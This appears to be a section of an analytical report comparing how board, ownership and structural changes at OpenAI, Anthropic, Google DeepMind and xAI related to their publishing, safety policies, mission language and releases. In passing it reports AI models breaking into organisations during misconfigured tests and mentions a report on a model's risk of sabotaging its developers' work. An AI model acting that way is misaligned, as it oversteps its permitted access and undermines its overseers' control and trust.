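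For a better measure he recommended the AI Safety Index, whose earlier editions had graded OpenAI. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and includes technical safety research among its 37 indicators. In the section containing that indicator, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. This fits Finke's impression that OpenAI and Anthropic are close. But the grade also covers the companies' plans for controlling very capable AI, their internal monitoring and their support for outside researchers, so it doesn't measure their publishing separately.

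### Restrictions at Google DeepMind

Reports from inside the labs can reveal what the counts miss. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive.

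The restrictions reportedly went beyond trade secrets. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such research can matter for safety because users and other developers need to know how models fail. Finke also wrote that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though this is secondhand and he gave no examples.

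DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. That doesn't address whether the company suppressed unflattering results. An embargo is easier to defend than suppression, since the paper eventually appears, but the two can look the same in a yearly count. If a lab that finishes ten papers a month starts holding each one for six months, it will publish 60 papers instead of 120 in the first year, even if it suppresses nothing, and return to 120 the next year.

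Departures may have reduced publications too. Zeki Data, a company that analyses the movement of technical staff, told Nolan that DeepMind had hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the publication rules, which may have driven away people who wanted to do open science. Nolan's sources also mentioned better-paid offers and shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer told her that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

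DeepMind is the clearest case of a lab restricting publication for commercial reasons, and it did so without a new owner or chief executive. Google had owned it since 2014, and co-founder Demis Hassabis was still running it when the restrictions became public. He gave up day-to-day control more than a year later, in August 2026. Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic explains the restrictions much better than a change of control does.

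### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's best-documented dispute about publishing concerns AI's effects on jobs. In late 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about releasing unfavourable findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The economic research team had lost at least two people. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

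CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) noted OpenAI's response that it had only expanded the team's scope. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can study more subjects while its managers become more selective about the results. The company kept publishing on the subject. Before he left for METR, Cunningham co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. The team later reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

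Counting papers would not detect the problem that Cunningham described. Suppose OpenAI's economists complete ten studies, five favourable to AI and five not. If OpenAI publishes all the favourable ones and one of the others, it will have published a respectable number of studies, but 83% of them will be favourable, compared with half of all ten. OpenAI could answer the accusation by listing the studies its economists proposed to publish and explaining what happened to each.

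The team's position in the company is a reason to take the accusation seriously. The team was once part of Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness group, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was moving it when that group closed. By late 2025 the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, managed the team and reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane's work includes defending the company in public, which gives him an interest in favourable findings, whether or not he ever interfered with a paper.

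Brundage, who left partly to publish more freely, said he had found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because OpenAI was now so prominent and people reviewed its work from so many angles. This suggests a cause other than the new directors. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous a year before they arrived, and a famous company will worry more about how newspapers, regulators and courts might use its research. Fear of bad publicity is partly commercial, but it could have grown as quickly under the old board.

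### Looking for a break

None of these series shows a clear break when OpenAI's board changed. The yearly figures from Strauss and colleagues include only one full year after November 2023, and many papers from early 2024 would have described research that began under the old directors. They also don't list OpenAI among the institutions where they noted a marked decline. OpenAI's 64 papers average about 12 a year, so the yearly count could easily vary by three or four by chance.

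Delaney and colleagues' totals combine papers from before and after the board change, so they can't be used to compare the two periods. Finke's data are better suited to that comparison, but he assumed that each company's safety share changed continuously. If OpenAI's share had jumped or dropped in a single month, his curve would have shown a more gradual change around that date.

Finke found that the safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, where nobody had replaced most of the directors. A simple difference-in-differences estimate would therefore suggest that the change of control increased safety research, but there are other explanations. OpenAI may have withheld more of its capability work, and Finke missed some of Anthropic's safety posts. Safety research also became much more common across the field after 2023, including at universities, so OpenAI's rise may only reflect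 that trend.

OpenAI was already secretive about GPT-4 before the new board arrived, and a count of papers would not have shown this because the company still published a technical report. The later complaints from Brundage and Cunningham fit a continuing move towards secrecy at least as well as a change that began with the new directors.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring is even harder to assess. The data from Strauss and colleagues end seven months before it, and Finke's data end within about two months of it. A useful comparison would need at least a year of later papers, and probably more, because research begun after the restructuring takes time to publish.

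## Mission statements and public language

OpenAI can change its mission statement faster than its research, so a shift in priorities could appear in the statement first. American charities must describe their mission every year on Form 990, the tax return that supports their exemption from income tax. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed one for every year since 2016, so the filings cover the periods before and after its board changed.

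### The mission on the tax returns

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. The wording changed in five of those years.

| Return for | Mission wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance digital intelligence so as to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI technology; to share plans openly |
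| 2018 | Drops the part about sharing plans and working with a larger community |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI itself will now "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

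Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the last change and wrote in The Conversation that OpenAI had dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. He based his charge that OpenAI was putting profit first on this edit. Only the 2022 and 2023 tax returns had contained the word "safely", although Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier return had. But all eight earlier returns had mentioned safe AI technology in the mission, so OpenAI removed a longstanding reference to safety, not just one word.

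The change of directors does not explain the history of "safely" well. OpenAI added the word to its return for 2022, which was due before the board changed in November 2023. It kept the word in the return for 2023, which it could not complete until the year ended, after the new directors had arrived. The return for 2024 dropped the word. That return covers the year before the recapitalisation, but OpenAI filed it in late 2025, and it became public that November, just after the recapitalisation closed. The deletion therefore appeared roughly two years after the new directors arrived and close to the change in structure. The date OpenAI drafted the new line is not public.

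### An old sentence in a new place

The mission in OpenAI's 2024 tax return comes from its 2018 Charter, which defined the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter's next sentence, which the return omits, adds that the company will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself or help others to do so.

Gioino presented a passage from December 2024 as OpenAI's explanation. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". But the passage describes events in 2019, and OpenAI published it almost a year before the tax return for 2024 became public. It explains where the return's mission sentence came from, but not why that sentence didn't appear on a tax return until the one for 2024. OpenAI may simply have been tidying up the wording, but if so it was slow, since it edited the mission on its tax returns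 three times between 2020 and 2022 without adopting the Charter's sentence.

The phrase about financial return was out of date for years before OpenAI deleted it. According to OpenAI's own history, by 2020 the company had to show that its technology could earn revenue before investors would provide more capital. Yet its tax returns for 2020 through 2023 still described it as unconstrained by any need for financial return. Deleting the phrase made the tax return more accurate, but using the deletion to date OpenAI's commercial turn would place that turn at least four years too late.

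Losing "safely" could matter more, because the mission has legal uses. Willison noted that the tax authority can compare a charity's conduct with its stated mission. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Ebrahim argued that it will be hard to hold them to account for safety if the mission never mentions it. Under the short wording, a director can still defend delaying a release because an unsafe AGI would not benefit humanity, but can also defend going ahead because people benefit from getting the model sooner. The old wording favoured caution slightly more, though it did not achieve much in practice. The mission already promised responsible deployment when OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling Toner.

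OpenAI still discussed safety elsewhere in its 2024 return. In describing the year's work, it reported grants for AI safety and alignment research and "steps towards safe deployment" of its video model, Sora.

The financial figures on these returns are also a poor guide to priorities. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI had moved most of its staff to the new for-profit company, which the nonprofit's figures left out, so the work had not shrunk as much as the expenses. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP that the forms were poorly suited to showing how much OpenAI focused on its charitable mission. The nonprofit's grants rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, the year in which OpenAI dropped the profit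 caps, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### From the Charter to Altman's principles

The newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, offers a better comparison with the Charter because both set out principles for carrying out the same mission. The Charter has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. *Our principles* has five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

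Safety no longer has its own heading. Altman discussed it mainly under resilience, where he wrote that OpenAI must make safe systems and continue its work on alignment. He also expected periods when labs and governments would have to solve serious safety problems together before OpenAI went further. Under empowerment, he promised caution under uncertainty and fewer constraints as evidence comes in.

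Altman left the Charter's most demanding promise out of the principles that he said now guide OpenAI's work. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI is now planning a stock market listing, and keeping this promise could mean giving up most of its future revenue. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, so the promise may still stand. In the principles, he also defended the company's huge purchases of computing power, which he attributed to its belief in universal prosperity. The headline of The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described the list as doubling as a justification for business decisions.

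This change is stronger evidence of a commercial shift than the missing "safely", because a specific and expensive commitment no longer appears. It came six months after the recapitalisation and more than two years after the board changed. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and he could easily start by explaining the tax wording.

### Counting words in 424 articles

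A mission statement is a few lines long, so one edit can look more important than it is. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo of the University of Illinois studied a larger sample of OpenAI's language. They collected 424 articles, dated from December 2015 to July 2025, from the News and Research pages of OpenAI's website and added 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics".

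The researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form and grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one. They counted how often each concept appeared each year. For a second analysis, they used software to pick out distinctive two- and three-word phrases and convert each into a list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings got similar lists, which a clustering program used to group them. The researchers then read and named the groups. They also read the articles that mentioned ethics or that OpenAI had tagged as safety-related.

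Mentions of safety rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, while annual mentions of ethics peaked at 7. Of the 424 articles, 16 used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but 7 of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

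The word was more common in OpenAI's research, where it appeared in 31 of 180 publications, though usually in passing. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. In the clustering, phrases about security, governance and transparency overlapped on the website, with safety at the centre, but were further apart in the publications.

### What the totals leave out

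The yearly figures are totals, so they grow whenever OpenAI publishes more or longer articles. A rate per article would correct for part of this, but Wilfley and colleagues did not report how many of the 424 articles came from each year. Over the whole period, safety terms appeared 1,688 times, or about four times per article. They gave yearly article counts only for News posts that OpenAI had tagged "Safety", which allow a rough adjustment.

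| Year | Safety mentions | Posts tagged "Safety" | Safety mentions per tagged post | Alignment mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 2 | 32 | 57 |
| 2023 | 384 | 13 | 30 | 37 |
| 2024 | 687 | 10 | 69 | 40 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 11 | 29 | 18 |

The fourth column is not a true rate, because the mentions come from every article on the site and the tagged posts are only a small part of those articles. OpenAI has also changed its tags over time, but the sixfold rise in 2023 matches the growth in safety posts almost exactly. Only 2024 stands out, and the figure was back at its earlier level by 2025, so if the new directors made OpenAI talk more about safety, the effect did not last.

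The rise also began before they arrived. They were in place for less than six weeks of 2023, yet mentions increased by 320 that year and by 303 in 2024. Another increase of 320 would have brought the 2024 total to 704, close to the actual 687. Two years are far too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these numbers of a break in November 2023.

Article totals are missing, but comparing two words from the same year avoids that problem because longer or more numerous articles should raise both counts. OpenAI mentioned alignment 89 times for every 100 mentions of safety in 2022, 10 times in 2023 and 6 times in 2024. This fits the suspicion that the company's attention moved from research on controlling future systems towards the safety of its products, but nearly all of the fall came in 2023, mostly under the old board. An unusually large number of alignment posts in 2022 could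 also have raised the starting point.

Word counts also combine different uses of the same word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mainly as the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions. By 2024 it usually referred to usage rules or public policy. Mentions of safety rose to 121 in 2019 and fell to 27 the following year, probably because OpenAI released a set of training environments called Safety Gym in 2019. Every reference to the board's Safety and Security Committee now adds to the safety total, whether or not the committee does anything, and so would an article announcing the closure of a safety team.

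Even the low figure for ethics is inexact. The yearly counts add up to 16 mentions, but 11 articles mention ethics once and 5 mention it at least twice, which makes at least 21. The yearly counts may cover fewer forms of the word than the reading by hand did. The discrepancy hardly affects the finding that ethics was rare, but small differences between years mean little.

### Ethics-washing or more to report

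On its own, the mission in OpenAI's tax return would suggest that the company had dropped safety, while the counts from its website might suggest that it cared roughly ten times as much about safety in 2024 as in 2022. Neither measure shows what the company spent or which releases it delayed.

Wilfley and colleagues interpreted the website's language as ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting any real constraint. In their view, OpenAI treated ethics as part of safety and alignment, which made it easier to win over engineers, investors and partners. They thought this favoured technical staff and compliance work over questions of justice and the communities that AI affects.

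The mission edit, which the researchers did not use as evidence, gives this reading some support. A company engaged in washing would likely speak freely about safety in non-binding articles and say less about it in legally binding documents, and OpenAI's language changed in this way. However, the company accepted new safety conditions in its agreement with California's attorney general at around the same time, so it was not removing safety from every binding document.

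The website counts make it harder to support the claim that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety. The word "ethics" never appeared more than twice a year before 2024, so there was little to absorb. The three publications that used it most date from 2018 to 2020, and their outside co-authors may partly explain its frequency. More importantly, washing is a gap between words and conduct, and the study measured only words. It calls for further research on how such statements correspond to technical practice.

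OpenAI also had much more to report. By the end of 2024, two years after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, and the company had published a safety framework and system cards and announced a board committee. More capable models create more dangers to test for and describe, regardless of who sits on the board.

Changes in research elsewhere fit this explanation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers from across the field by subject. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting them rose from 18% to 60%. The study linked the change to the arrival of chat models. OpenAI's turn towards risk and testing may therefore have been part of a wider shift, although its launch of ChatGPT helped start that shift.

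Both readings could be partly right, and researchers could learn more by sorting the 687 safety mentions from 2024 by hand. Outsiders can check a test result or a description of a safeguard, but not a general assurance that OpenAI takes safety seriously. If assurances made up most of the growth in mentions, the case that OpenAI was ethics-washing would be much stronger.

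## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compared with OpenAI

OpenAI's releases, safety rules and public language all changed after November 2023, but its closest rivals were changing too. If new directors made OpenAI more commercial, labs that kept the same leaders should have shifted less. Anthropic gave a trust meant to protect its mission the power to choose most of its board, Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and Elon Musk has run xAI since he founded it, so the three labs differ widely in who can overrule their leaders.

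### How a trust came to choose most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's structure from working there. Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation with a conventional board, then added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's lawyers, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

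The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which has very little financial value but lets them elect directors. They could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and pick their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can request company information and get advance notice of certain major decisions, although Anthropic can withhold confidential customer data or refuse requests whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

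In December 2023 the trust had filled one of the five seats, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It later chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. It next appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, on 14 April 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board* (Das, 2026). Anthropic announced that his appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority, which means four of the seven directors. The other three are Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

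This was a change of control, because the power to choose most directors passed from shareholders to the trust. But it went in the opposite direction to the change critics suspect at OpenAI. It followed a plan from 2023, and no director had to give up a seat. If the people who choose the directors determine how commercial a lab becomes, Anthropic should have grown more cautious after April 2026.

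The trust's choices make that prediction less certain. The trust picked experienced business leaders, none of whom had made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026, was one of the first trustees, but the chair is now Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. In January 2026, the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). After reading the company's prospectus for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

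The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirmed from the prospectus, but a majority of the board can. During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. The trust had then chosen one of the five directors. His assurance is weaker now that it has chosen four of seven, which is a majority.

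### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made its largest retreat from a safety commitment seven weeks before the trust's appointees gained their majority. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had required safeguards for each level of model capability. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards do not keep up with capabilities, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

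Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new versions in detail.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause development and release | No pledge to pause |
| Stronger safeguards in future | A commitment that Anthropic could relax if a rival lacked equivalent ones | A recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic will follow if others do or if it has a clear lead |
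| Protection against theft by states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at AI that compresses two years of progress into one |
| Reporting | Mostly about individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

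Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

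This argument depends on how much safer Anthropic makes its rivals. Suppose four labs each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If Anthropic stopped, its point would disappear, so staying is safer only if its departure would add more than one point to the other three labs' combined risk. That could happen if they lost its research or faced less pressure to match its safeguards. Nobody has a good estimate of that effect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is large.

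The second reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, for example, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that its newest model had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic may have been fixing a bad incentive, but it also dropped a rule just as the rule was about to become burdensome, much as OpenAI revised its own framework the day before releasing o3. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

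Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Williams and Freund agreed that the old pledge was conditional, but added that many people had taken it as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

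Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. I give more weight to their remaining objections than to their change of mind.

A pause would have shown the public that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will attract much less attention. Without giving up much, Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the danger rivals already create.

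Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. The directors the trust had chosen, at most half of the board by then, also voted for the change. They may have found the argument about competitors convincing or been unwilling to oppose management. Either way, Anthropic loosened its best-known safety promise without a board crisis or any visible objection from those meant to protect its mission.

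The policy became slightly stricter after the trust gained its majority. Version 3.2, from 29 April, gives the trust the right to request outside reviews of risk reports, veto the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. OpenAI's old directors lacked rights like these when they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Some of the non-binding goals have also led to real work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

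### Going public under founder control

A board with a majority of mission appointees did not stop Anthropic from going public. It filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026, the same month as OpenAI, and later priced its shares at $83. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia.

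The prospectus sets out five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
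| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None on general matters |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how to vote the 50.1% on shareholder proposals and in the election of the other three directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) noted that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

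*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper on Ben & Jerry's, thought this was the arrangement's best feature. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who fear removal will back off if investors strongly object. But a trust that always backs off protects investors better than it protects the mission. Since the listing, outside investors can no longer credibly make this threat on their own. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust instead.

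OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees would have a formal say in a similar dispute. Mowshowitz adds that their special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so staff who have given up the most money have the most influence. This is a sensible safeguard against a vote driven by share prices, though employees may still be reluctant to vote against the founders they work for.

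Unlike the trustees, the founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million shares for each founder, including some options, worth around $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would leave each with about $4 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would still cost each founder roughly $400 million.

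Voting control doesn't protect Anthropic from pressure by its suppliers either. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would come to about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than those payments. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it can easily pay for now. But that money and the proceeds of the listing together cover only about a quarter of the total commitment. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, and Anthropic must pay much of it whether or not it uses the computing power. Google and Amazon are among the largest suppliers, and each also holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Neither has general votes, but an investor that supplies computing can have influence without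 them, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Prospectuses list anything that could hurt shareholders, so the warning is weak evidence of what the founders intend. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, in order to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

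### Pauses before and after the listing

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face in July, also paused some of its training that summer. Anthropic is a founder-led company with a trust and OpenAI is under a nonprofit, yet they responded in much the same way to similar accidents, which suggests that the accidents influenced their decisions more than who appointed their directors did.

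Amodei announced Anthropic's next pause on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends on its builders' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

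The pause is some evidence that Anthropic has not started to put its new shareholders first, since a company that had would be unlikely to stop its main product launches within two weeks. But the pause may not have cost the shareholders much. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected a short delay, or thought that it made an expensive accident less likely. The pause could also help Anthropic's reputation, because AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company. It will be better evidence if Anthropic keeps to it after a rival releases a stronger model and starts taking its customers.

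It is too early to judge the listing's long-term effect. In other industries, the companies that lost inventors and produced less original work after going public did so over several years.

### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014 and made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google agreed but never publicly named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring and left ethical oversight to a panel made up mostly of its own executives.

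DeepMind nevertheless remained mainly a research lab for nine years after the sale. In September 2022 it described a chatbot called Sparrow but did not release it to the public. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The combined lab released Gemini that December, and Google soon built it into its consumer products. DeepMind later also tightened its rules on publishing research.

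Google controlled both labs before the merger, so no new owner caused this shift. Google had been able to steer DeepMind towards products since buying it in 2014, and did so when a competitor threatened its business. The sale may still have mattered, because an independent DeepMind could have refused. But any effect took nine years to appear, so a study comparing the lab shortly before and after the sale would have missed it.

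Some of Google's safety practices after the merger resemble OpenAI's. Google published its first safety framework in May 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote and that cited global competition. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a promise in 2014 that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. Hassabis led the lab both times, so keeping a founder in charge did not preserve the promise.

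### xAI under one controller

Musk registered xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, in March 2023. CNBC found in state records that the company had given up that status by 9 May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI merged with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June, and the Straits Times noted that the listing concentrated power with Musk.

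xAI's legal duties and parent company changed, but Musk was in charge throughout. Its safety record was poor and did not move much after it gave up its benefit status. The Future of Life Institute's index graded it D− in December 2024 and D in both editions of 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, then published one in August along with its first full safety framework, which was three months late by its own timetable. In the December 2025 transparency index it scored 14 out of 100, far below OpenAI and Anthropic.

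All these measurements date from after May 2024, so they cannot show whether giving up the status made xAI less careful. In 2025 xAI had no mission in its legal form, but it published more about safety than it had before, possibly because critics and regulators were demanding it. No similar measure yet compares xAI's conduct before and after the SpaceX purchase.

### The four labs side by side

A dash in the table means that no comparable evidence exists yet.

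| Lab | Change | Date | Releases afterwards | Safety afterwards | Publication afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most of the board replaced | November 2023 | Faster about a year later | Shorter tests by 2025, looser framework | No clear break |
| OpenAI | Recapitalisation | October 2025 | Ads within four months | Pauses after accidents | — |
| Anthropic | Trust appointees gain a majority | April 2026 | Already speeding up since 2024 | New powers for the trust, pauses after accidents | — |
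| Anthropic | Listing, with 50.1% of general votes for founders | November 2026 | General release of new advanced models paused | — | — |
| Google DeepMind | Sale to Google | January 2014 | Few products of its own until 2023 | Ethics board promised, members never named | Continued to publish widely |
| Google DeepMind | Merger with Google Brain | April 2023 | Gemini within eight months | First framework in 2024, late model card in 2025 | Stricter rules by 2025 |
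| xAI | End of benefit status | By May 2024 | — | Low grades, little change | Low transparency |
| xAI | Purchase by SpaceX | February 2026 | — | — | — |

The labs' safety frameworks show the strongest sign of a common cause. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures, and OpenAI added its provision on rivals that April. Within about six months, three labs with very different owners had all said that their safeguards might depend on those of their rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

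Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI also each released an important model or tool without the system or model card that reports its safety testing, although only OpenAI had replaced its board. Anthropic published system cards with its main models on launch day during the same months, so competition did not force every lab to delay its safety documents.

However, the labs are poor control cases for one another because they react to each other's releases and rules. OpenAI may have written its provision on rivals partly because Anthropic already had one.

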